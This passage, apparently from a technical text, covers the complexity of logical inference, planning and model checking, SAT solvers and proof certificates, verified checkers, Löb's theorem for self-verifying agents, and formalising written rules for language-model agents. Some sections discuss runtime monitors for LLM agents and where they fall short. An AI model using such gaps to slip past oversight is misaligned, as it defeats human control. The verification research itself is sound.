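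Horn rules of the form "if all of these are true, so is that" avoid this difficulty. For each rule, a program counts the premises it has not yet proved. Whenever it proves a symbol, it lowers the count of every rule with that symbol as a premise. When a count reaches zero, it adds that rule's conclusion to the proved symbols. It crosses off each premise at most once, so the running time is proportional to the total length of the rules. However, a designer cannot use Horn rules to say "there is a pit in [2,2] or [3,1]".

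First-order logic, which the situation calculus uses, adds variables and the words "all" and "some". It has a sound and complete proof procedure, so a program can eventually confirm every entailment. But Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can also recognise every query that is *not* entailed. If a prover has run for an hour without a result, the designer cannot tell whether no proof exists or the prover just needs more time.

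When a plan's actions have definite outcomes, the time needed to check it depends on whether the starting state is fully known. If it is, a program can simulate the plan, and 30 steps with 20 fluents take at most 600 updates. When several starting states are possible, one from which the plan fails is enough to refute it, and a program can confirm the failure quickly by simulation, so the problem is in co-NP. It is also as hard as entailment, because a plan with no steps is certain to succeed exactly when the knowledge base entails the goal.

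Finding a plan is harder partly because the plan can be very long. Twenty fluents can represent a counter with 2²⁰ values, and if each action adds one, going from the first value to the last takes 1,048,575 steps. Bylander proved in 1994 that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. If the number of steps is fixed and each step is written out in full, the problem is only as hard as satisfiability, which is one reason planners raise the step limit gradually.

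An agent that cannot sense has to plan with sets of states instead of single states. Twenty fluents give about a million states, and 2 to the power of that many sets. *Conditional planning* therefore describes planning without observation as harder than planning with full observation, but notes that the two are hard to compare directly. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) and Rintanen (2004) give the exact results for conformant and contingent planning.

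The table's last two rows concern two families of temporal formulas, which Jamroga and Penczek define in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*. In computation tree logic (CTL), "on every run" or "on some run" stands directly before each temporal word. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if it is true on every run. The drone's formula has both "eventually" and "in the next state" after a single "on every run", so it belongs to LTL. LTL checking is exponential in the length of the formula because the automaton for the negated formula can be exponentially larger. Most specifications are short, so the size of the system usually matters more.

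Checking takes still more computation when there are several agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, points out that CTL checking becomes PSPACE-complete when the input is a list of separate agents instead of the combined system. Another logic, ATL, expresses what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time if every agent sees the whole state. If agents see only part of it and remember everything they have seen, no program can decide every case. The survey calls partial observation the realistic case for language-model agents, although no real agent has the unlimited memory that the undecidability result assumes.

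### How a solver skips most of the models

The query about a pit in [1,2] needs almost no search. Solvers work with clauses, which are "or" sentences, and the rule for [1,1] contains the clause ¬P12 ∨ B11. Once the program has added P12, only B11 can make this clause true, so the program sets B11 to true. This contradicts ¬B11, and the program reaches the contradiction without guessing any values.

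When only one possibility remains in a clause, a solver fixes the value it requires, a step called unit propagation. When this fixes no more values, the solver guesses a value for some symbol and propagates again. If it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks to the latest guess and tries the opposite value. This procedure is called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland.

Modern solvers also learn from contradictions. The following clauses have seven symbols and therefore 128 models:

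1. a ∨ b ∨ c
2. ¬p ∨ q
3. ¬p ∨ r
4. ¬q ∨ ¬r
5. p ∨ s
6. p ∨ ¬s

Suppose a solver takes the symbols in alphabetical order and tries "true" first.

- It guesses that a, b and c are true. Nothing follows from this.
- It guesses that p is true. Clause 2 then makes q true, clause 3 makes r true, and clause 4 is violated.
- It traces the contradiction back. Both q and r are true only because p is, so clauses 2, 3 and 4 together entail ¬p. The solver adds ¬p as a seventh clause.
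- The new clause does not mention a, b or c, so the solver withdraws all its guesses and sets p to false. Clause 5 makes s true, and clause 6 is violated. There is no guess left to reverse, so the clauses are unsatisfiable.

Without the learned clause, the solver would go back to c, set it to false and run into the same two contradictions again. It would do this for each of the seven ways to make clause 1 true, reaching 14 contradictions instead of two. If clause 1 had 20 symbols, the solver would reach 2,097,150 contradictions without learning and still only two with it. Every learned clause follows from the original ones, so adding it never changes the answer. The learned clauses also form the core of a proof that another program can check.

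In a talk on the history of solvers, the developer Biere names Grasp (1997) and Chaff (2001) as the seminal programs with clause learning. Solvers have kept improving since. When Biere ran past competition winners on the same computers and the same 2022 problem set, the winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 problems, and the 2021 winner solved 284.

The SAT Competition deliberately collects challenging problems. The winner of the 2025 main track solved 327 out of 400, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). An answer of "unsatisfiable" counted only if a proof checker confirmed it. The 2026 winner solved 276 from a different set of problems, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by a research group that competed in other tracks.

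Extra hardware helped less than one might expect. SAtRes reports that the best solver on 32 processor cores solved 300 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and that the same solver solved 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. The 800-core runs could use 32 times as much processor time per problem as the main track allowed, and they solved 25 more problems than the main track's winner.

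The 2025 winner left 73 problems unsolved, providing neither a model nor an accepted proof within the limits. A timeout like this certifies nothing, so a plan being checked for failure may be safe or may fail in a way the solver was about to find. The hill-climbing methods that Zettlemoyer lists as sound but incomplete have a similar limitation. They start from some assignment and keep changing it to satisfy more clauses. They can find a plan quickly, but their failure to find a counterexample does not show that there is none.

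### When there are too many states

Temporal model checking takes time proportional to the size of the transition system, which can grow exponentially with the number of parts. The two trains that share a tunnel have eight reachable states. With n trains there are (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 6,144 for ten trains, about 11.5 million for 20 and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for 50. This growth, called state explosion, occurs whenever a system's parts can change separately.

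Symbolic checking represents a whole set of states by one formula instead of listing its members. Jamroga and Penczek's equation for "always φ, on every run" shows how a program can then work with sets:

AG φ ≡ νZ.(φ ∧ AX Z)

AG means "on every run, always", AX means "after every possible step", and νZ stands for the largest set Z that satisfies the equation. To find this set, a program starts with all states. In each round, it keeps only the states where φ is true and from which every step leads to a state in the current set. When a round removes nothing, the program checks whether the set contains all the initial states.

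Two trains and a signal have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states. Requiring that the trains are never both in the tunnel leaves 16. The next round removes two states in which one train is in the tunnel, the other is waiting and the signal is green. The round after that removes two more, in which the other train is still away. Further rounds remove none of the remaining 12. These include the initial state, with both trains away and a green signal, so the property holds on every run.

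The sets for 20 trains have millions of members, but their descriptions can be short. A common format is the binary decision diagram, a graph in which each path answers a series of yes-or-no questions. For the reachable states of the trains, the diagram has to distinguish only a few cases after each train, such as whether any train so far is in the tunnel, so its size grows in proportion to the number of trains.

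Symbolic checking loses no accuracy, but its diagrams aren't guaranteed to stay small. A diagram that tests whether two 20-bit numbers are equal has 62 nodes if it compares them bit by bit, and 3,145,727 if it tests all the bits of the first number before any of the second. For some sets, the diagram is large whatever order the bits are tested in.

### Checking only the first k steps

Bounded checking translates runs of a limited length into a formula for a satisfiability solver. To look for a run that reaches a bad state within k steps, the program tests

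Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

The check uses the planning formula with a bad state in place of the goal. Any model of the formula describes a real counterexample. If the formula has no model, no run reaches a bad state in its first k steps, but the result does not cover step k + 1.

For the drone that blocks itself, the check misses the fault if k is one step too small. Each action counts as one step, and a state is bad if the drone has not finished but neither task can continue. With k = 3 the formula has no model, so a designer who stopped there would approve the program. With k = 4 the solver finds the run in which both kinds of memory are full. No run has more than six actions, so a check with k = 6 covers every run. In general, k has to be large enough for the program to get to every reachable state, which can take a million steps in a system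 with a 20-bit counter.

To refute the claim that an event eventually happens, the solver searches for a loop, such as the one that keeps train 2 waiting forever. The formula requires a step from sₖ back to some earlier state and requires the event to be false in every state from s₀ to sₖ.

Induction can use short checks to prove a property for runs of any length. The program checks that the property is true in every initial state, and that every step from a state with the property leads to another such state. If both checks pass, the property holds in every run. For the trains, the second check fails at first, because if train 1 is in the tunnel and train 2 is waiting at a green signal, one step puts both in the tunnel. No run ever reaches this state, but the check includes unreachable states. The designer can repair the proof by strengthening the property to require a red signal whenever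 a train is in the tunnel. A failed check may therefore only mean that the property was too weak.

### Merging states and removing parts

An abstraction merges states that differ only in details the designer hopes are irrelevant. The smaller system has a step from one group of states to another whenever some state in the first group has a step to some state in the second. The smaller system is an over-approximation, because it has a counterpart for every real run but may also have runs that match no real one.

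Suppose there are 20 trains and the property concerns only trains 1 and 2. The abstraction can keep the signal and the exact state of these two trains, but only record whether any of the other 18 is in the tunnel. It has 12 reachable states instead of 11.5 million, and would still have 12 with 2,000 trains. If trains 1 and 2 are never in the tunnel together in the abstraction, they never are in the real system. All the trains follow the same rules, so the result holds for any other pair.

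If the designer also leaves out the signal, the checker reports a collision in which train 2 follows train 1 into the tunnel. This is a false alarm, since the real train 2 would face a red light. Counterexample-guided refinement automates the repair. A program tests whether the real system can follow the reported run and, if not, adds back a detail that rules out that run, here the signal. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a checker for language-model agents could merge low-risk actions such as read-only queries and concentrate on the dangerous ones, but present this as a direction for research.

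An over-approximation supports only claims about every run. Without the signal, a check of the smaller system would also wrongly show that both trains are in the tunnel on some run. A check can err in the opposite direction by leaving out real behaviour, as the satellite checks did when they allowed only thruster x to break. Any counterexample it finds is real, but a positive result does not cover the inputs that the designer left out.

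Slicing removes whole parts of a program that cannot affect the formula. If the drone also had a three-step task that blinked a lamp and used none of the other tasks' beliefs, the number of states would rise from 16 to 64. Slicing out the lamp task brings it back to 16, and the check gives the same answer for a formula about which memory is free, as long as the formula doesn't depend on counting individual steps.

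The guarantee depends on the slicing tool finding every connection between the parts. Even if a designer wants to know only whether the drone sends back its dust results, the photo task matters because the photographs fill the storage that the dust task needs. A slicing tool that missed this connection would remove the photo task, and the checker would wrongly report that the dust results always arrive.

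### Attaching probabilities

On the slippery floor, the agent needs two successful forward moves to get from [2,1] through [1,1] to [1,2]. Probabilistic checking attaches a probability to each step. If every attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, a program can compute the chance of arriving from a given square with n attempts left:

chance(square, n) = 0.8 × chance(next square, n − 1) + 0.2 × chance(square, n − 1)

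The chance of arriving is 64% with two attempts, 89.6% with three, 97.3% with four and 99.3% with five. The agent therefore meets the specification "reach [1,2] within five attempts with probability of at least 0.99". If some choices have no known probabilities, for instance because they depend on another agent, the checker can compute the lowest and highest chances of arriving across all possible choices.

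The result is exact for the given probabilities, but someone has to supply them. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the chance of arriving within five attempts falls to 91.3%. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which would be false if a wheel were broken. Dantas and colleagues review ProbGuard, which monitors language-model agents using probabilities learned from recorded runs, so its estimates depend on how well those runs represent future use.

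Simulating random runs and counting the failures takes even less computation. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,000 fails. This bound is useful for an agent that delivers parcels, but it is weak evidence about a disaster that might occur once in a million runs.

### The scale reached for language-model agents

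Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems for verifying language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Software engineering and autonomous web navigation can take 50 to more than 500 actions, and none of the 38 studies demonstrates temporal model checking on plans that long.

A program can simulate a fixed plan of 500 actions from a known start in 500 steps, so length alone is not the obstacle. But when the agent can choose again after every result, the number of sequences to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five possible tool calls at each of 30 steps give about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences. The survey puts the number of options per step at around 100,000, the size of a language model's vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic, because a checker only has to distinguish tool calls that differ in their effects, and many sequences lead to the same state. For example,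 the drone's two tasks can interleave in 20 ways but have only 16 states between them.

Larger systems can be checked when the designer fixes the possible sequences of steps in advance. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, checks workflow graphs, which show an agent's permitted steps and how they connect. It combines the graph with an automaton for the rule, which takes computation proportional to the product of their sizes, and finishes in under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because it comes from one study of 18 workflows. The method cannot cover an agent that invents its next steps as it goes.

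For such agents, a runtime monitor can check each action just before the agent carries it out. The survey cites a time of milliseconds per rule for one such tool, AgentSpec, and the time per action does not increase with plan length. But such a monitor cannot detect whether a permitted action leads to a state from which every continuation breaks a rule.

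## Checking the proof and the program that produced it

Every check so far relies on the program that carries it out being correct. If a solver reports that the plan through [2,2] can fail, it also returns a counterexample, a cave where the plan fails, and anyone can replay the plan there. For the plan through [1,1] it reports only "unsatisfiable", so there is nothing to replay, and a solver that skipped half the search because of a bug would report the same result.

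Wrong answers of this kind do occur. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) asked the solver z3 whether a set B could contain 0, contain only numbers from 0 to 3, and have four members in its union with itself. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, yet z3 answered "unsatisfiable". Another solver, clasp, gave the same answer for a program with two solutions. To protect users from such errors, a solver can record how it reached its answer, and a much simpler program can check the record.

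### A proof in two lines

The earlier example of clause learning had six clauses, and the contradiction comes from five of them: ¬p ∨ q (clause 2), ¬p ∨ r (3), ¬q ∨ ¬r (4), p ∨ s (5) and p ∨ ¬s (6). The solver learned ¬p and then reached a contradiction. In the proof format LRAT, symbols are numbers (here p is 4) and a minus sign means "not". The whole proof is:

```
7 -4 0 2 3 4 0
8 0 7 5 6 0
```

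Each line contains the number of a new clause, the clause itself, a zero, the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it, and another zero. The checker tests a line by assuming the new clause is false and going through the listed clauses in order.

- Line 7 adds ¬p. With p true, clauses 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same contradiction from which the solver learned ¬p, so the checker accepts the line.
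- Line 8 adds the empty clause, which no model can satisfy. Clauses 7, 5 and 6 lead to the solver's final contradiction. The checker accepts the line, so the original clauses have no model.

Solvers usually write an older format, DRAT, which leaves out the clause numbers and the hints. A DRAT checker has to find the relevant clauses itself, which can take thousands of propagations for a single line. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) therefore splits the work between a fast, untrusted program that adds the hints and a simple checker that checks the result. The paper reports a proof in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, that if the checker accepts any proof for a set of clauses, the clauses are unsatisfiable. The theorem holds wherever the proof came from, so a bug in the solver or in the program that adds the hints can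 only lead to a rejection.

Both formats also allow lines that do not follow from the original clauses, as long as adding them leaves at least one model if there was one before. In the cave, any arrangement of pits that fits the agent's observations still fits them with an extra pit in [2,2]. A proof that [1,2] has no pit may therefore contain the line P22, although the knowledge base doesn't entail it. Only the empty clause at the end is certain to follow from the original clauses, so the other lines may not be true of the cave.

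### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some proofs are far too long for a person to read. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether one can divide the natural numbers into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They used one symbol per number to represent which part it is in, and two clauses per triple to prevent all three numbers from being in the same part.

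A solver found such a division for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. Heule and colleagues showed that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 by splitting the problem into a million cases, proving that the cases cover every possibility, and refuting each one. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours. Checking it takes another 16,000.

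*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, which used a formally verified checker. The proof with hints was 389 terabytes, and the check took 2,608 days of processor time. Verified checkers have since become much faster. On 65 large proofs, Philipp's checker matched the speed of a fast unverified one when both ran on a single thread, though he measured this on one laptop that was also doing other work.

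### A validator with a proof of its own

A plan needs no separate proof, because a validator such as VAL can check it by simulating it. But the validator may have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) defined what a valid plan is in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL. They then wrote an efficient validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition.

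Abdulaziz and Lammich compared their validator with VAL on plans for problems from past planning competitions. VAL crashed on 111 of them. Its most serious bug, which this test did not reveal, is that it sometimes confuses different facts. If an action requires P(OA, OB), VAL also accepts the action when the state contains P(O, AOB) instead, because the two look the same without spaces and punctuation. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepts. Years of use on the standard problems would not have exposed it, because none of those problems has names that VAL would confuse in this way.

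The verified validator is about as fast as VAL, but users still have to know that its definition makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact not listed in a state as false. If a designer lists only what the agent in [2,1] knows, the list has no pit in [2,2], and the validator will approve the route through that square, correctly by its definition. The proof of the validator doesn't prevent this because the assumption is part of the definition.

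### Evidence that no plan exists

Sometimes a designer wants a guarantee that *no* plan exists. If the goal is a forbidden state and no sequence of actions reaches it, then no agent limited to those actions can reach it, whatever program chooses them. Planners used to report that no plan existed without giving any evidence. To discourage guessing, the first competition for proving that problems have no solution disqualified a planner from a group of problems if it falsely claimed that one of them was unsolvable.

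Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that the planner should return a set of states with three properties:

1. The starting state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. Every action that is possible in a state in the set leads to a state in the set.

Suppose the cave has pits in [2,2], [1,3] and [3,1], and the goal is to be alive in [4,4]. The planner can return the set of all states in which the agent is dead or is in [1,1], [1,2] or [2,1]. From these three squares, each step forward leads to another of them, into a wall or into a pit, and a dead agent stays dead. By the same kind of induction as for the trains, an agent that starts in the set never reaches the goal. The description of the set is short even though it covers an agent facing any direction, with or without its arrow.

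A verifier tests the third property separately for each action, as an entailment between formulas, without having to find the set or list its members. This takes polynomial time in the size of the set's description if the planner writes it in a suitable format, such as a binary decision diagram. However, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that in the worst case the description grows exponentially with the problem, unless two complexity classes that most researchers consider different are equal.

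Eriksson and colleagues tested the idea on 702 unsolvable problems with two search methods.

| Search method | Planner alone finishes | Planner also writes the evidence | Verifier confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The remaining cases exceeded the time or memory limits, so a user who required evidence would have lost roughly a third of the results. This was a first prototype, and later work extends the approach.

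- *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies it to costs. The set now contains pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it, and the evidence shows that no plan costs less than a given bound. Together with a plan that costs exactly that much, it proves that the plan is the cheapest.
- Wang and Abdulaziz cover actions that take time, such as mending a fuse while a match burns. A verified program translates the problem into timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks. An ordinary model checker examines them, and a verified checker then confirms its result. The model checker can therefore be as complicated as its programmers like.
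- Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, verifies a validator for a related proof system, because the existing one, written in C++, could itself have bugs.

Verifying the translation is worth the effort. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) used a verified translation from planning problems to clauses as a reference for testing a leading planner, and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reports that no plan of a certain length exists. If such an error comes from the translation, the solver can produce a valid proof that the wrong clauses are unsatisfiable.

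### What remains to be trusted

Philipp found a clear example of a valid proof for the wrong problem. Solvers let users add a temporary assumption, ask a question and then withdraw the assumption. A new solver called Sundance ignored the withdrawals. In the cave, a program might assume P12, get the answer "unsatisfiable", withdraw P12, and then assume P22. If P12 is still there, the answer is again "unsatisfiable", and the agent concludes that [2,2] has no pit. A verified checker would accept the proof because the clauses it received are contradictory. To catch the error, the checker has to read the original problem instead of the solver's version.

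Unverified checkers can fail too. The program lrat-check accepted an empty clause even when the hints led to no contradiction or there were no hints. It would have accepted line 8 of the proof above with clause 6 missing, although the other clauses have a model. Even a verified checker can report the wrong result. In one test, Philipp swapped the commands that report acceptance and rejection, so the program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The altered program still passed verification because the theorem covered the computation but not the printed message. He has since extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

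| What a user still trusts | What can go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder | The clauses describe a different problem | Verify it, or keep it short enough to read (the one for the Pythagorean triples has 19 lines) |
| The program that reads the files | It misreads a symbol, as drat-trim did when it took −010 for −8 | Compare two independently written readers |
| The checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Prove it correct |
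| The proof assistant | It accepts a false theorem about the checker | Let a small kernel check every step, as Isabelle does |
| The compiler | It turns a correct checker into faulty machine code | Use a verified compiler, or two checkers built with different compilers |
| The hardware | A fault changes the result | Repeat the check on another machine |

Philipp's work is a single-author preprint, and AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs. His bug reports are easier to confirm than the rest because each comes with a small example. Within days, the maintainers of clasp fixed both defects he reported.

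### An agent that certifies its own reasoning

Each proof of correctness relies on another program or logic that somebody has to trust. An agent could avoid this if it could prove, in its own system, that everything the system proves is true. Two theorems show that it can't if the system is consistent, can reason about basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Arithmetic matters because numbers can encode proofs, which turns "X is provable" into a statement about numbers.

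- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: such a system cannot prove its own consistency.
- Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies to agents: if the system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X.

Suppose the agent could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. The theorem applies to claims about the cave too. The agent in [2,1] has no proof that [2,2] is free of pits. If it could prove "if I can prove that [2,2] has no pit, then it has none", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that [2,2] has no pit, without any new observation.

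The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that the system proves "if X is provable, then X".

1. Construct a sentence S that the system proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then X". A standard technique for self-reference makes this possible.
2. If S is provable, the system can check its proof and so prove "S is provable". From this and S it can prove X. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then X is provable".
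3. With the assumption, this gives "if S is provable, then X". That is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S.
4. The system checks this proof and obtains "S is provable". By step 3, it proves X.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the conditions this argument needs, so they become inconsistent if they also allow sentences like S. This does not affect the formulas about the trains in the tunnel, because none of them refers to itself.

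A proof of its own consistency would not be worth much to an agent anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove that sentence too.

The agent can still check a particular proof. To check the two-line proof above, it goes through two lines and five clauses. If every step is correct, the agent has derived the conclusion itself and doesn't need a general theorem about everything it might prove. It can also prove general theorems about weaker systems. For example, Isabelle's logic is much stronger than the propositional reasoning in LRAT proofs, so Isabelle can prove that an LRAT checker never accepts a false refutation.

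The limit becomes a practical problem when an agent tries to build a successor or rewrite its own code and to approve in advance everything the new version will prove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result that an agent can prove a successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. In a long line of successors, each would be able to prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions constructions that avoid this decline. It also mentions a simpler remedy, which is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to prove theorems. The first agent can then check each proof before acting, as a verified checker does with an untrusted solver.

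*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible change to an agent's code, whether the change is an improvement. A program can decide this if the agent considers only finitely many changes and evaluates each within a fixed bound, but the result then doesn't cover what the new code does beyond that bound.

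## Turning written rules and stated beliefs into logic

A verified proof checker cannot establish whether its input clauses describe the right problem. This is a serious weakness for agents built on language models, because most of them have no logical knowledge base. Their rules are paragraphs in a prompt or policy manual, and their plans are text. Before a solver or model checker can use these, someone has to formalise them, that is, translate them into logic. Researchers now mostly use language models for this, but the models are much better at getting a formula's syntax right than its meaning.

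### One rule, three formulas

Suppose an airline gives its booking agent the rule "a booking may be cancelled only within 24 hours", meaning 24 hours after the customer made the booking. Write MayCancel(b, t) for "the agent may cancel booking b at hour t", booked(b) for the hour of the booking and departs(b) for the hour of the flight. A correct formula is

MayCancel(b, t) ⇒ t − booked(b) ≤ 24

A translator could also produce either of these:

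- t − booked(b) ≤ 24 ⇒ MayCancel(b, t). The arrow points the wrong way, so the formula permits cancellations on the first day and forbids none after that.
- MayCancel(b, t) ⇒ departs(b) − t ≤ 24. The clock is wrong, so the formula restricts cancellations to the last day before the flight.

Both formulas parse and both are satisfiable, so a solver accepts them without a warning. The table shows which requests each formula forbids.

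| Request to cancel | Correct formula | Reversed arrow | Wrong clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours after booking, 200 before departure | not forbidden | not forbidden | forbidden |
| 30 hours after booking, 200 before departure | forbidden | not forbidden | forbidden |
| 30 hours after booking, 10 before departure | forbidden | not forbidden | not forbidden |

Testing only the request in the middle row would catch the reversed arrow but miss the wrong clock. Testing the request in the last row would catch both errors.

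Under the correct formula, this rule does not stop the agent from cancelling at hour 10, but the formula doesn't entail that the agent may cancel then. Many readers would take the airline's sentence to grant that permission too, which would turn ⇒ into ⇔, and only the airline can say which it meant.

### How often a translation keeps its meaning

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate English task descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which planners usually receive their problems. Each model read a description of a task with blocks, a robot that carries balls or a floor to be painted, along with the PDDL file that defines the actions, and had to write the start and the goal in PDDL. Dantas and colleagues, citing these results, report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning.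 The figures describe language models of 2024.

GPT-4o had no training for the task. Of the problems it wrote, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% had a plan that solved them, and 24.8% were correct. The smaller model Gemma 2 27B had the highest share of correct problems, 34.2%, after training on such translations. So for about 70% of the descriptions, GPT-4o wrote a problem that a planner could solve and a validator could approve, but that didn't match the description.

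To measure correctness, Zuo and colleagues had to decide when two PDDL files describe the same problem. With only two blocks, for instance, the goal "b1 is on b2" implies that b2 is on the table and that the robot's hand is empty, so a file that lists all three facts is equivalent to one that lists only the first. Their program adds every fact that is true in all reachable goal states, turns both files into graphs, and tests whether the graphs match.

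Some of the errors have little to do with understanding the task. The models often declared types for the objects, as many published PDDL files do, although the files they were given had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when the evaluation ignored these declarations. The 24.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model would misread an instruction, but it does show that finding a plan is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

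Newer results for temporal formulas are much better. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators propose formulas, converts the candidates into automata to compare their meanings, and uses the differences to guide the generators towards a common answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict datasets, but the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The high scores therefore apply to sentences with a reasonably clear meaning, and older scores on the unfiltered data are hard to interpret. When *NeuroSTAR* was applied to driving law, the main obstacle was vocabulary, because a formula can use only the basic symbols that the system provides, and the law covers things that have no symbol.

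### Checking plans that a language model has translated

A study at the bank JP Morgan tested the whole route from text to verdict. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, took plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models, and asked whether each plan was valid. A language model translated the task and the plan into input for the temporal model checker NuSMV:

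1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. The starting conditions fix the variables' initial values.
3. Each action becomes an update of the variables, with its preconditions as a guard on the update.
4. A variable called "stage" makes the actions happen in the plan's order.
5. The goal becomes the formula F(goal), "eventually the goal is true".

For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly.

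| Language model | Route | Accuracy | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | Asked directly | 99.59% | none |
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | Asked directly | 80.37% | none |

Accuracy excludes cases where syntax errors in the translation prevented a result. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-5's accuracy by the formal route to about 89%. That route also took three times as long.

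The gap probably exists because a translation has to get every fact, precondition and effect right, in syntax that NuSMV accepts, while a direct answer only has to get the verdict right. One omission in the translation can reverse the verdict. With GPT-5's translations, 99.44% of the plans that passed the formal check were valid, but only 93.34% of the valid plans passed. This pattern fits the explanation, because leaving out a starting fact or an effect tends to make a later action impossible, which causes a valid plan to fail.

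The recipe can also accept faulty plans. If the translation only guards each update, NuSMV skips any action whose precondition is false, so a plan with an impossible but unnecessary action passes. This is the difference between projection and legality that Brachman and Levesque drew for the robot with full hands. A plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it also satisfies F(goal), which only requires the goal to hold at some point.

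Unlike a bare "valid", the formal route leaves a file that an engineer can read, run again and check against further rules, and a failed check comes with a run that shows where the plan goes wrong. But the guarantee applies only to the file, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. They did not measure how often this happened. On this evidence I would not replace the direct judgement with the formal one. Running both and having a person read the plans on which they disagree seems a better use of the extra time.

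### Amazon's repeated translations

AWS's policy checker, which returns the results "valid", "invalid", "satisfiable" and "impossible", translates everything several times and compares the translations. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the method, and a later version under the same title (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives fuller results. The method works in two stages.

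1. Ahead of time, a language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and rules. A program merges variables with similar descriptions, and experts can then correct the rules.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C.
3. A solver compares the three translations. The confidence score of a pair is the share of translations that entail P ⇒ C without making P contradictory. By default, all three must do so, or the checker reports that the translation is ambiguous.
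4. The solver tests whether the policy and P together entail C.

One of their examples is a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and the chatbot says no, since the total is $35.75. But the park also sells credits that cost 60 cents and cover a dollar of admission each. Using them caps the discount at 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of that and cost only $9, so the total with tax falls to $35.34. The solver finds this counterexample and reports "satisfiable" instead of "valid". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, both accepted the chatbot's answer.

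An and colleagues' main result is a soundness of more than 99%. They use "soundness" to mean one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which is not its meaning in logic. The total includes decisions in which the checker approved nothing. They ran 563 test statements three times each, using policy translations that no expert had corrected.

| Translations | Valid statements approved, of 1,131 | Other statements approved, of 558 | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
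|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three, at least two agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Three, all agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |

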